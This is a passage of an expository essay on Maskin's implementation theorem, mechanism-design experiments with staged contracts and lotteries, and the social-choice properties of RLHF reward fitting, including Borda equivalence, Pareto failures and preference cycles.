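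Maskin and Sjostrom note that with three or more alternatives, no mechanism can implement plurality rule or the Borda count, even in a weaker sense. This weaker sense requires every equilibrium outcome to be one the rule picks, but allows some of the rule's picks never to occur.

A town can still hold a plurality election, but no game, including the election itself, has equilibria that always produce the winner of an honest plurality vote. If Rubio's supporters know the other voters' preferences, they have a good reason to vote for Kasich.

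If rankings contain no ties and there is always a Condorcet winner, the rule that chooses that winner satisfies monotonicity. Suppose Kasich beats both Trump and Rubio head to head, and then some rankings change without lowering him against either. Every voter who preferred Kasich to Trump still does, and likewise for Rubio, so Kasich still beats both. The rule also satisfies no veto power, since with three or more voters, a candidate ranked first by all but one of them has a majority against everyone else.

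The argument fails once cycles are possible. Suppose that in the cycle with Ann, Ben and Cara, a rule chooses the bridge, which loses to the tunnel. Now suppose Ben swaps his top two options, so that he ranks the tunnel first, the ferry second and the bridge last. The bridge hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking, but the tunnel now beats both rivals. A rule that chooses only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one must therefore drop the bridge, which violates monotonicity. The same reasoning applies if the rule initially chooses the ferry, the tunnel or more than one of the three.

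Competitive markets pass in many cases. Serrano's example has two traders and two goods. One trader starts with 3 units of the first good and 9 of the second, and the other starts with 9 and 3. Each trader's welfare is the product of the two amounts, and market prices would give each of them 6 units of each good. If the second trader pretends to care more about the first good, the prices change and leave this trader with about 7.4 units of the first and 5.3 of the second, which is better than 6 and 6. A planner who asks people for their preferences and calculates prices therefore gives them a reason to lie. But with at least three traders, a mechanism can implement the market outcome in Nash equilibrium, provided that everyone always ends up with some of every good.

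### Single winners and dictators

Voters usually want one winner. Suppose voters can have any strict ranking of the alternatives, and at least three alternatives can win. Then every rule that always picks a single winner and that a mechanism can implement in Nash equilibrium is dictatorial.

Suppose Pat gets the ferry by reporting honestly but would get the bridge, which Pat prefers, by reporting a false ranking. Nobody else's ranking changes. Consider a third ranking for Pat, with the bridge first, the ferry second and the tunnel last.

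- If Pat's ranking changes from the honest one to this one, the ferry falls against nothing, since the bridge was already above it. By monotonicity, the ferry still wins.
- If it changes from the false one to this one, the bridge falls against nothing, since it is now at the top. By monotonicity, the bridge still wins.

The bridge and the ferry can't both be the single winner. So nobody can gain by misreporting preferences under a monotonic rule of this kind, and such a rule therefore has a dictator by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

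Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, conclude that when preferences can vary widely, using Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies does not allow any more single-winner rules to be implemented. A single-winner rule that works when people know each other's preferences would also work if each person only had to report their own. Implementing more rules requires restricting the preferences people can have, as the Condorcet rule does, or letting the rule pick several alternatives.

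A rule that can pick several alternatives may decide very little. The weak Pareto rule rules out an alternative only if everyone prefers the same other alternative to it. It satisfies both of Maskin's conditions on any domain, so a mechanism can implement it when there are three or more people. In the primary, it picks all three candidates because each is somebody's first choice.

The limits are stricter for two people. If all strict rankings are possible and a rule never picks an alternative when both people prefer another, a mechanism can implement the rule only if one of them is a dictator, even if the rule may pick several alternatives. This result doesn't apply to Mia and Ned because the authority had already narrowed their rankings down to two possibilities.

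Maskin's theorem is also connected to Sen's result on rights. Suppose a monotonic rule picks an alternative alone whenever everyone ranks it first. If everyone prefers the bridge to the ferry, this rule can't pick the ferry. If it did, it would still have to pick the ferry after everyone moved the bridge to the top of their list, because the ferry wouldn't fall below any alternative it had beaten. But the rule must then pick only the bridge. When all strict rankings are possible, the rule therefore never goes against a unanimous preference, and by Sen's theorem it can't give two people even minimal rights. Maskin and Sjostrom credit this conclusion to Bezalel Peleg. No mechanism can implement a rule that always protects both Prude's and Lewd's choices and also gives people their shared favourite whenever they have one.

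### Rules that use strength of preference

Sen wanted rules to take account of how much people gain or lose. Nash equilibrium can't reveal this information. Suppose Hal prefers x to y and Ida prefers y to x in two situations. In the first, Hal would gain 8 units of welfare from x and Ida would lose 2. In the second, Hal would gain 1 and Ida would lose 8. The utilitarian rule picks x in the first and y in the second, even though each person ranks the options the same way in both.

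But each person ranks the outcomes the same way in both situations. Whether a set of messages is an equilibrium depends only on whether each person prefers some other outcome they could reach, not on how strongly. Every mechanism therefore has the same equilibria in both situations, so it can't give x in one and y in the other. Leximin fails for the same reason if the worst-off person changes while everyone's ranking stays the same.

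Lotteries help only partly. If a mechanism can offer Ida a gamble between her best and worst alternatives, her choice may show how much she values the middle one. This makes her utility cardinal, but it doesn't allow comparisons between people. A government that wants to favour the worst off has to learn who they are in some other way.

### When the theorem binds

Both halves of the theorem assume that people know one another's preferences. This is plausible for Kay and Lea, or for a homeowner and a builder who both know how often the plumber failed to turn up, even if neither could prove it in court. But it is implausible for a national election, where every voter would have to report the rankings of all the others under Maskin's mechanism. Economists have extended the theory to people who are unsure of one another's preferences. The main results are similar, but each person must also be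 willing to reveal what only they know.

The theorem also depends on the requirement that every equilibrium be good. If one good equilibrium were enough, the mechanism that ignores a single dissenter would work for any rule, monotonic or not, as long as there were at least three people. How much this requirement matters depends on whether people would settle on a bad equilibrium when an honest one is available. Honesty is an obvious choice to coordinate on, but if everyone gains from a shared lie, they have a reason to coordinate on that instead.

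Maskin's theorem also assumes that people reach an equilibrium. Maskin (2011), in *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, argued that this assumption causes much less trouble in designing mechanisms than in most other uses of game theory. Maskin and Sjostrom are more cautious. They cite James Jordan's result that people who adjust their messages step by step will generally not settle at the equilibria of mechanisms that implement market outcomes.

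Rule 3 has attracted the most criticism, because a contest to name the largest number has no best move and resembles no real institution. Serrano answers that the rule is a device for proving what is possible, and that designers can find more natural mechanisms for particular problems. This is a fair defence of the proof, but passing Maskin's test still doesn't guarantee a town a usable procedure. The criticism doesn't apply to the negative half of the theorem, because its proof doesn't rely on any particular mechanism.

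Even the negative half of Maskin's theorem covers only mechanisms in which everyone acts once, at the same time, and the outcome must be exactly right. Solomon has more options if the women can respond to each other in turn, or if he will accept a very small chance of the wrong outcome.

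## Ways round Maskin's condition and how they fared in the laboratory

Economists have found several ways to implement rules that violate Maskin monotonicity, such as Solomon's. They have also paid people to play the resulting mechanisms, with mixed results.

### A contract in three stages

John Moore and Rafael Repullo showed in 1988 that a mechanism in which people act in turn can carry out almost any rule that picks a single outcome. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, give an example with a buyer and a seller, here called Rosa and Sam. Sam will deliver a good that is worth 70 to Rosa if its quality is high and 20 if it is low. Both will know the quality, but a court can't check it. They want to agree in advance on a price of half the good's value, either 35 or 10.

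This rule violates Maskin monotonicity. If the quality changes from low to high, trading at 10 does not fall relative to any other outcome in either person's ranking, because Rosa now wants the good more and Sam cares only about money. A monotonic rule would therefore have to keep the price at 10.

The following contract still produces the right price:

1. Rosa announces that the quality is high or low.
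2. Sam can accept the announcement, in which case they trade at 35 or 10, or challenge it.
3. If Sam challenges, Rosa pays a fine of 25 and gets a new offer, at 75 if she announced high and 25 if she announced low. If she buys, Sam receives the price and her fine. If she refuses, Sam also pays a fine of 25 and a third party destroys the good.

When the good is worth 70, the payoffs are:

| Rosa announces | Sam | Rosa then | Rosa gets | Sam gets |
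|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Accepts | – | 35 | 35 |
| High | Challenges | Buys at 75 | −30 | 100 |
| High | Challenges | Refuses | −25 | −25 |
| Low | Accepts | – | 60 | 10 |
| Low | Challenges | Buys at 25 | 20 | 50 |
| Low | Challenges | Refuses | −25 | −25 |

We can work backwards from the last stage. If Rosa lies and Sam challenges, she does better by accepting the new offer, so Sam gains from challenging. If she tells the truth, she would refuse the new offer, so he doesn't challenge. Rosa therefore gets 35 by telling the truth and 20 by lying. If the good is worth only 20, she would refuse either new offer, so Sam never challenges and she truthfully announces low.

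The lie is still part of a Nash equilibrium. If Rosa announces low and plans to refuse any new offer, Sam does best to accept her announcement. But her plan isn't credible, because once Sam had challenged, refusing would cost her 45. Moore and Repullo count only subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each person's plan is their best choice at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Vartiainen (2007), in *Subgame perfect implementation*, gave the exact condition under which a staged mechanism can carry out a rule this way.

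Maskin and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that staged mechanisms let people write contracts about facts that no court can check. Economists had argued that firms buy one another instead of signing agreements because such contracts are hard to write. But firms hardly ever use staged mechanisms. One possible reason is that Rosa and Sam would both gain by cancelling the contract and trading when it requires destroying a good worth 70 to her. Maskin and Sjostrom note that these mechanisms can fail if people can renegotiate, although the general results seem to hold in economic settings with three or more people.

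### Slight doubt

The contract also requires Rosa and Sam each to be certain about the quality and about what the other knows. Aghion, Fudenberg and Holden, in *Subgame Perfect Implementation with Almost Perfect Information and the Holdup Problem*, showed that very small doubts can destroy the honest equilibrium.

Suppose that high and low quality are equally likely, that Rosa and Sam each get a private signal that is right 95% of the time, and that both act honestly on their signals. Rosa's signal is low, she announces low, and Sam challenges. She infers that his signal was high, so one of the two signals is wrong. Each is equally likely to be wrong, so she now expects the good to be worth 45 and buys it at 25. But then Sam would also challenge after a low signal, because he would get 50 instead of 10, so honest play is not an equilibrium.

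More accurate signals disagree less often, but this doesn't solve the problem, because when they do disagree, each is still equally likely to be wrong. Aghion and four co-authors proved in 2012 that a rule must still satisfy Maskin monotonicity if a staged mechanism is to carry it out exactly and keep working under slight doubt.

### Lotteries and fines

Another way round the condition is to accept a small chance of the wrong outcome. Hitoshi Matsushima in 1988, and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen (not Amartya) in 1991, proved that for any rule based on rankings, a mechanism can make that chance as small as we like. The result requires that there are at least three people, that nobody is indifferent among all the alternatives, and that people judge lotteries by their expected utility.

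Plurality rule shows why lotteries help. It violated monotonicity in the Republican primary because Trump lost when Rubio's supporters moved Kasich to first place, even though Trump had not dropped below another candidate in anyone's ranking. Suppose that, before the switch, the rule had chosen a lottery giving Trump a 98% chance of winning and Kasich and Rubio 1% each, instead of choosing Trump outright. Rubio's supporters prefer this lottery to one giving Trump 98% and Kasich 2% while they rank Rubio above Kasich, but they prefer the second lottery once they rank Kasich above Rubio. The chosen lottery has then fallen below the other in their ranking, so monotonicity no longer requires the rule to choose it.

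Maskin and Sjostrom's proof extends this to all rules based on rankings. If every alternative has some chance of winning, any change in a person's ranking of lotteries makes the chosen lottery fall relative to some other lottery, so Maskin's condition holds. No veto power also holds, because nobody has a favourite among these lotteries, since each person would always prefer slightly more probability on their best alternative. Maskin's theorem then applies to the lotteries.

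Kartik and Tercieux (2008) point out in *Implementation with Evidence* that the unlikely outcome can be arbitrarily bad, a well-known weakness of this approach. In a dispute like Solomon's, that outcome might be cutting the child.

Lotteries can also improve Maskin's own mechanism, which depends on a contest to name the largest number. In *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) let the mechanism use lotteries and impose fines or payments. They proved that a mechanism with finitely many messages can then exactly carry out a single-outcome rule if and only if the rule is Maskin monotonic. The rule does not have to satisfy the no-veto-power condition, and the result holds even with only two people.

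Each person reports their own preferences as well as everyone's, and the report about oneself replaces the number used in Maskin's mechanism. People have reason to report truthfully whenever an unwanted equilibrium could arise, and comparing their reports then rules it out. Nobody pays a fine in equilibrium, even one in which people choose their messages at random, and the mechanism still works if people have slight doubts. It avoids the most criticised part of Maskin's mechanism, but it doesn't help Rosa and Sam, because their pricing rule isn't monotonic.

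### Evidence and a dislike of lying

The mechanisms so far assume that people can say anything, true or false, and don't mind lying. Kartik and Tercieux drop this assumption. A worker who has produced ten chairs can show an employer ten or fewer, but not twelve. Some people also dislike lying, even if only slightly.

Evidence-monotonicity roughly applies Maskin's condition to combinations of an outcome and the evidence people give. Suppose the situation changes from A to B, and the chosen outcome, x, does not fall relative to any other outcome in anyone's ranking. Someone who dislikes lying was content to report A and get x when A was true, but in B would rather report B and get x. The combination of x and a report of A has therefore fallen in that person's ranking, although x itself has not, so the rule may choose a different outcome.

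Kartik and Tercieux prove that any single-outcome rule is workable if one person has even an arbitrarily small preference for honesty. There must be at least three people, and whatever the outcome, at least two of them must always want a different one. People dividing a cake meet this second condition, since only one of them can have it all.

Unlike staged and approximate mechanisms, this approach can also distinguish between two situations in which each person's ranking stays the same. Suppose Hal, Ida and Jo all know which of them is worst off, and at least one of them slightly dislikes lying. A mechanism could then, in principle, divide the cake by leximin, even though each of them would rank the divisions the same way whoever was worst off.

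### Maskin's mechanism in Barcelona

Cabrales, Charness and Corchón (2003), in *An experiment on Nash implementation*, tested a simplified version of Maskin's mechanism on 60 people in Barcelona. In each of ten rounds, groups of three learned the colour of a card, which determined what each member would earn under each of three outcomes. Their rankings always formed a Condorcet cycle, so the rule had to give one person their first choice, another their second and the third their last.

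Each person reported a colour, proposed an outcome and named a number from 1 to 3. The numbers mattered only if all three people reported different colours, in which case the sum of the numbers determined whose proposal won. Half the participants played a version that fined a lone dissenter who otherwise had nothing to lose by dissenting.

| | No fine | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | 68% | 80% |
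| Truthful reports of the colour | 57% | 67% |
| By the person due to get their first choice | 93% | 90% |
| By the person due to get their second choice | 55% | 66% |
| By the person due to get their last choice | 23% | 44% |

In theory, if nobody chooses at random, all three report truthfully in every equilibrium. All three did so in only about 13% of cases without the fine and 20% with it. The mechanism reached the right outcome much more often than that, because this requires the truth only from the person who likes that outcome best and one other. It also did better than always assuming the likeliest colour, which would have been right at most 60% of the time in any session.

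Most participants seem to have understood the game, since 84% of the outcomes they proposed were the best for them. More surprisingly, even without the fine, some people told the truth when it brought them their last choice. Lying would have cost these people nothing, and might have earned them more, as long as the person due to get their own first choice was truthful, as nearly all were. Cabrales and colleagues explain this by a taste for truth-telling, and attribute some of the other choices to mild risk aversion. They chose this explanation after seeing the data and call it ad hoc, but a taste for truth-telling is the kind of preference that Kartik and Tercieux's theorem requires.

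### Fear of telling the truth

Aghion and colleagues had 348 students in Melbourne trade under Rosa and Sam's contract. Each student stayed a buyer or a seller throughout, and played ten rounds in which information was certain and ten in which signals were wrong 5% or 10% of the time.

When information was certain, the later stages worked almost as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and only 4.1% of truthful announcements of high quality, and buyers who had lied almost always took the new offer. Yet buyers with a good worth 70 announced a value of 20 in 30.8% of cases.

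To find out why, Aghion and colleagues ran another experiment with 90 people and rewarded buyers for accurate predictions. The table compares the buyers' average predictions with what sellers did. It also gives the resulting expected payoffs when the good is worth 70 and buyers respond sensibly to a challenge.

| | Buyers' predictions | Sellers' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a challenge after the truth | 30.4% | 9.1% |
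| Chance of a challenge after a lie | 58.7% | 85.0% |
| Expected payoff from the truth | 16.8 | 29.5 |
| Expected payoff from a lie | 36.5 | 26.0 |

Buyers overestimated how often sellers would challenge the truth and underestimated how often they would challenge a lie. In 72.7% of cases where buyers told the truth, their own predictions implied that they would have earned more by lying. Much of the honesty therefore came from the buyers themselves rather than from the contract's incentives. Buyers who lied every time never found out how rarely sellers challenged the truth.

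Another version of the contract prevented sellers from challenging an announcement of high quality. Lying fell sharply when information was certain, which is good evidence that fear of such challenges had caused most of it. This simpler contract works only when one side's report is enough.

Slight doubt about the signals increased lying, as the theory predicted. Buyers lied in 45.9% of cases when signals were wrong 5% of the time, and in 52.2% when they were wrong 10% of the time. An error rate of only 1% raised lying about as much as 5% did. But sellers still challenged more than 85% of lies, so lying remained a mistake on average. Much of the increase seems to have occurred because doubt made buyers more pessimistic about telling the truth and more optimistic about lying.

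### Retaliation against justified challenges

The Melbourne contract made revenge expensive, since a buyer caught in a lie had to give up 45 to cost the seller 75. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) tested a contract with much larger fines, under which revenge was cheap.

Sellers first chose how much effort to make, which determined whether the good was worth 260 or 120. Buyers then announced a value between 100 and 300, in steps of 20, and paid a fine of 250 if the seller challenged. If the good is worth 260 and the buyer announces 240, a challenge lets the buyer purchase it at 245, which is 15 better than refusing. But refusing costs the seller at least 495, since the seller loses both the price and the buyer's fine.

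Fehr and colleagues' online appendix covers 460 rounds of trade. Buyers told small lies in 54% of cases after high effort and 61% after low effort. Sellers challenged an announcement of 240 after high effort only 18% of the time. Most sellers who faced a small lie expected the buyer to refuse the new offer. Buyers understood this, and 82% thought a seller would be unlikely to challenge an announcement of 240, or would never do so.

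In a version with 52 people, Fehr and colleagues lowered the ordinary price to make honesty more attractive. Small lies fell to about 16%, but buyers still refused most of the offers that followed a justified challenge. The change also created a new problem, because 38% of buyers overstated the good's value after high effort. Buyers who feared being challenged even if they told the truth were more likely to overstate.

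In a version with 40 people, the experimenters also cut the fine to 80. After high effort, sellers now challenged every lie, but 41% of buyers announced 100, the lowest value possible. These buyers expected a challenge, bought at 105 and kept 75 after paying the fine. Telling the truth would have earned them 90, but they would have lost 80 if the seller had challenged it.

When traders could choose whether to use the contract, buyers opted out in 58% to 65% of cases across the three versions. They had some reason to, because in the first five rounds with the lower price and the large fine, a pair lost a combined 7.9 on average, while traders without the contract could count on 90.

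Fehr and colleagues then added a desire for revenge to the theory and used the revised theory to design another mechanism. This mechanism gives the seller a grievance too whenever a challenge is justified, so the seller is willing to challenge despite the risk of retaliation. People told the truth much more often, and trade became more efficient. But the new mechanism isn't better for every group, because for some strengths of the desire for revenge it has an equilibrium in which buyer and seller agree on a lie, while the original contract has only honest equilibria.

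### Redesigned mechanisms and other tests

Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, kept two stages but had both people report at the same time. They prove that such mechanisms can carry out any single-outcome rule when people know the facts, and that small doubts do not undermine them. This robustness must be weaker than the kind that makes Maskin's condition necessary again, since the mechanisms can also carry out rules that violate it. In the laboratory, the new mechanism produced more truth-telling and greater efficiency than several earlier ones, and people were willing to use it when given the choice. The failures in Melbourne therefore don't show that every staged mechanism will fail.

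Mechanisms that depend on long chains of reasoning have done less well. Abreu and Matsushima designed some in which people reach the right outcome by ruling out bad strategies round by round. Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas tested versions with 4, 8 and 12 stages in 1996. Only the 8- and 12-stage versions gave people the correct incentives, but the 4-stage version performed best. A later experiment by Sefton, Yavas and Elena Katok found that people follow only a few steps of this kind of reasoning.

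Experimenters have also tested Solomon's problem, with a prize in place of the child and the person who values it more in place of the mother. In 1997, Alexander Elbittar and John Kagel compared two mechanisms for solving it. Giovanni Ponti and colleagues tested two in 2003 because they suspected that the first player might choose badly out of fear that the other would act irrationally. Aghion and colleagues saw the same fear in their Melbourne buyers.

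### The theorem's assumptions in the laboratory

Experiments can't refute Maskin's proof, but they can test its assumptions about people, one of which is that they care only about the outcome. This assumption is often false, since many participants gave up money to tell the truth or to punish a seller. Honesty may make a rule workable even though it violates monotonicity, and revenge can ruin a contract that should work in theory.

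The theory also assumes that people reach an equilibrium. The Barcelona groups showed no clear trend towards the right outcome over ten rounds. When Aghion and colleagues extended play to 30 or 40 rounds, buyers with a high-value good still lied nearly 40% of the time at the end.

The experimenters told participants the payoffs, so the experiments don't show whether people in real disputes know one another's preferences. The participants were also strangers playing for small sums, about $10 each in Barcelona. A homeowner and a builder might take legal advice, renegotiate or expect to work together again, and any of these could change how they behave.

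Participants in the Barcelona game also had only three situations to distinguish, and Cabrales and colleagues warn that the mechanism might seem much more complex if there were more. Even three residents who rank a bridge, a ferry and a tunnel without ties can produce 216 profiles.

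## A chat model trained on raters who disagree

In the laboratory tests of mechanisms, the experimenters chose a social choice rule and then checked whether people's behaviour would carry it out. Developers of AI chat models usually collect people's judgments and fit a statistical model to them without first choosing a rule for combining preferences. The fitting still amounts to such a rule, and in simple conditions it is the Borda count.

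The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose someone asks a chat model whether it is wrong to eat meat, and the model can give three outputs. The balanced answer sets out both sides, the direct answer takes one side, and the refusal declines to discuss the subject. The raters, whose comparisons the developer uses in training, have the rankings in Maskin's first profile for the Borda count:

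| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Balanced answer | Refusal | Direct answer |
| 55% | Direct answer | Balanced answer | Refusal |

RLHF then has three steps:

1. Raters see two outputs at a time and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each output a a score r, called its reward. In the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a rater picks output a over output b is exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))). Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.
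3. The developer trains the chat model to produce outputs with high rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The formula gives each output a single reward, no matter who rates it. It therefore treats disagreement as random error around a shared opinion, although the two groups here want different answers.

### Why the fit gives a Borda ranking

If every pair comes up equally often, the best fit gives the balanced answer a reward of 0.53, the direct answer 0 and the refusal −0.99. Only differences between rewards matter, so the zero is arbitrary.

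| Pair | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced against direct | 45% | 63% |
| Balanced against refusal | 100% | 82% |
| Direct against refusal | 55% | 73% |

Every individual prediction is wrong, but each output's total is right. The balanced answer's two percentages add up to 145 in both columns, and the direct answer's add up to 110, including its 55% or 37% against the balanced answer. The totals always match at the best fit, because if an output won more often in total than the model predicted, raising its reward would make the data more probable.

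If we count each output as tying with itself, all outputs face the same opponents. A higher reward raises an output's predicted win rate against every opponent, so the output with the higher total win rate also has the higher reward. An output's total win rate is equivalent to its Borda count, since a rater who ranks an output above two others gives it two wins. The Borda totals of 245, 210 and 145 are the win totals of 145, 110 and 45 with 100 added to each.

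Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought this result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). They assume unlimited comparisons of uniformly random pairs and a reward model that can give each output any reward. They also add a small penalty on large rewards. Without it, an output that never wins would have no best reward, because lowering its reward would always improve the fit. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Halpern, Micha and colleagues trace the equality of win rates to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929.

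### What an extra output can change

No rater ranks the refusal first, but it determines which answer wins. If the raters compare only the other two outputs, the direct answer gets the higher reward, with 55% support. If they rank the refusal too, the balanced answer gets the highest reward. If the 45% then move the refusal to the bottom of their rankings, the direct answer leads again, as y did in Maskin's second profile.

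Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) produced this effect in a language model in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. Two fifths of the simulated raters preferred red, then green, then blue, and three fifths preferred blue, then red, then green. When the only options were red and blue, the RLHF model almost always said blue. With green added, it almost always said red. Giving one-word answers to a single question is much simpler than what a commercial chat model does, but the experiment shows that the effect predicted by the theory can occur in practice.

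The rewards also depend on how often each output appears in the comparisons. Suppose the developer draws both outputs in each comparison at random from a large pool containing many versions of the three answers. The balanced answer does 45 percentage points better than the direct answer against refusals and 5 points worse against everything else, so it gets the higher reward only if refusals make up more than 10% of the pool. A developer could therefore change which of the two gets the higher reward by sampling more paraphrases of the refusal, even if no rater changed their mind.

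This problem arises more naturally here than in elections because language models produce paraphrases easily. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed in 2025. It gives less weight to outputs that have many similar outputs in the pool, so that adding a near-copy hardly changes the other rewards. The developer still has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as near-copies.

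Some developers use a different rule, perhaps without meaning to. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce the raters' choices on each pair to a majority verdict before fitting. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, this apparent data-cleaning step changes the winner to the direct answer, which wins two contests.

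The last step of training can turn a small lead into a near certainty. Suppose the original model gives each of the three outputs a third of the time. With a fairly strong penalty for drifting from the original model, the trained model might give the balanced answer 55% of the time, the direct answer 33% and the refusal 12%. If the penalty is a tenth as strong, the balanced answer's share rises to 99.5%.

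### Reversing a unanimous preference

On these assumptions, RLHF satisfies the Pareto principle, because the Borda count does. But a real reward model also has to score outputs that no rater has seen. It computes rewards from features of the text, so changing one output's reward also changes the rewards of others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the fit can then reverse a unanimous preference. They study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an output's features. Their construction is easier to follow with two named features, detail and warmth. Suppose 75% of raters value both equally, while 25% want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth. There are three main outputs and a near-copy of each:

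| Output | Detail | Warmth | Detail of near-copy | Warmth of near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.99 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Everyone prefers C's near-copy to C. The majority prefer it because it gains more warmth than it loses in detail, and the minority prefer it because it has less detail. But the best Bradley–Terry fit gives about 0.75 points for each unit of detail and only 0.02 for each unit of warmth, so the near-copy gets a reward of −0.007, which is lower than C's reward of 0.

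The fit gives warmth no weight because of the main outputs. A and B are equally warm, so only detail can account for the difference between their rewards. The best fit puts B about halfway between A and C, so one unit of detail also accounts for the difference between C and B, leaving nothing for warmth to explain. The comparison between C and its near-copy has almost no effect on the fit because the two outputs are nearly the same.

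Ge and colleagues prove that a broad family of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry, can fail in this way. These methods can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fit to produce the majority's ranking whenever majority preferences form a ranking that some linear reward can produce. The fit in the example violates this criterion too, since the majority's ranking puts the near-copy above C.

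Their proposed remedy is a rule called "leximax Copeland subject to PO", where PO stands for Pareto optimality. It considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From the outputs that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one that beats the most others by majority vote, then fills each later place the same way. The rule satisfies both criteria, always ranks a majority's first choice at the top, and never demotes a winner for gaining support. The developer needs to know only which output the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous, but even this takes many more comparisons than raters normally provide. Ge and colleagues present the rule as a theoretical benchmark and don't claim that it outperforms existing methods.

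A more flexible reward model doesn't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the Pareto principle can still fail when rewards are polynomials of any fixed degree, or come from a simple neural network of any fixed width with bounded parameters. For each size of model, they construct comparisons that it gets wrong, but these don't show how often a large reward model makes such mistakes on real data. In the example above, the mistake would do very little harm because the two outputs hardly differ. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous.

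### Arrow's theorem and the choice of rule

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem directly to RLHF and concluded that "there is no unique voting protocol" for aligning AI systems democratically. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all his criteria, whereas Mishra's wording suggests that several do and that we can't choose among them. Once we weaken the criteria, there may be many acceptable rules or exactly one, as in Maskin's theorem on the Borda count.

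Mishra illustrates the problem with three outputs, here called P, Q and R:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | P | Q | R |
| 45% | Q | R | P |
| 25% | R | P | Q |

The October 2023 text wrongly gives P as the winner under plurality rule and Q as the winner under majority rule. Q wins under plurality rule, with 45% of first places. Pairwise majority rule has no winner, because P beats Q by 55% to 45%, Q beats R by 75% to 25%, and R beats P by 70% to 30%, which is a Condorcet cycle. If "majority rule" means instant runoff, R drops out and P wins with 55%. The Borda count puts Q first with 220 points, ahead of R with 195 and P with 185.

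The corrected table still supports Mishra's point that two developers with the same raters can produce different models because they combine the ratings differently. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rule, which would be useful whatever Arrow's theorem implies.

RLHF meets most of the theorem's premises, so it has to give up at least one of the criteria:

| Premise or criterion | In RLHF |
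|---|---|
| At least three alternatives | Met, since a model can produce countless outputs |
| Unrestricted domain | Met in effect, since the fit gives rewards whatever the raters choose |
| Only rankings count | Mostly met, since raters only pick one output from each pair |
| A transitive group ranking | Met, since rewards are numbers |
| Non-dictatorship | Met when many raters count equally |
| Pareto principle | Met if each output can have any reward, but not always otherwise |
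| Independence | Violated, as the refusal shows |

Training can escape two of these premises. A chat model doesn't need to rank its possible outputs; it only needs to produce one output, which it can choose at random. Dropping the ranking would not help without the randomness, because the impossibility also holds for rules that pick a single winner. The information premise can also fail, because raters who feel strongly choose more consistently than raters who hardly care.

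### Cycles among outputs

A reward model can't represent a cycle like the one in Mishra's table, because if P's reward is higher than Q's and Q's is higher than R's, P's must be higher than R's. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, some set of rewards agrees with the majority on every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle.

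They then asked how common cycles should be. With three outputs, about 6% of all the ways to divide raters among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. As the number of outputs grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast, even with only three raters. The probability that some output beats every other tends to zero, but more slowly. With three raters, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of outputs.

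These results assume that raters' rankings are drawn independently, either with all rankings equally likely or from a model in which no output is more than a fixed number of times as attractive as another. Real electorates are much more orderly than this, though the internet polls mentioned earlier were less so. Comparisons of chat outputs may resemble either, and we can't determine which from the theorems.

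A cycle also matters less if it involves only bad outputs, because a trained model would rarely produce them. It is more important to know how often the best outputs have no majority winner. Even when there is one, RLHF may fail to select it, as happens with the direct answer in the example about eating meat.

### Welfare lost in the comparisons

Ignoring how strongly people feel can do more damage than a cycle. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chat model that helps students apply to college. Information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, helps some users a lot and slightly annoys the rest. Suppose 20% of users gain 1 unit of welfare from reading about the grants and 80% lose 0.1. If we can compare these units between people, the information raises average welfare by 0.12. But 80% of raters pick the answer that leaves it out, so RLHF trains the model not to mention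 the grants.

The result changes if raters are less consistent. Suppose each rater follows a personal Bradley–Terry formula, with rewards equal to five times their welfare. Most users find the information only a slight nuisance, so they now reject it only 62% of the time, while those who need it choose it 99% of the time. The answer with the information therefore wins 50.1% of comparisons instead of 20%.

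*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much welfare a method can lose when raters behave like this. Its measure, called distortion, is the highest average welfare any model could achieve divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case over all groups of users. Welfare runs from 0 to 1, and β is the number that multiplies it in each rater's formula (5 in the example above).

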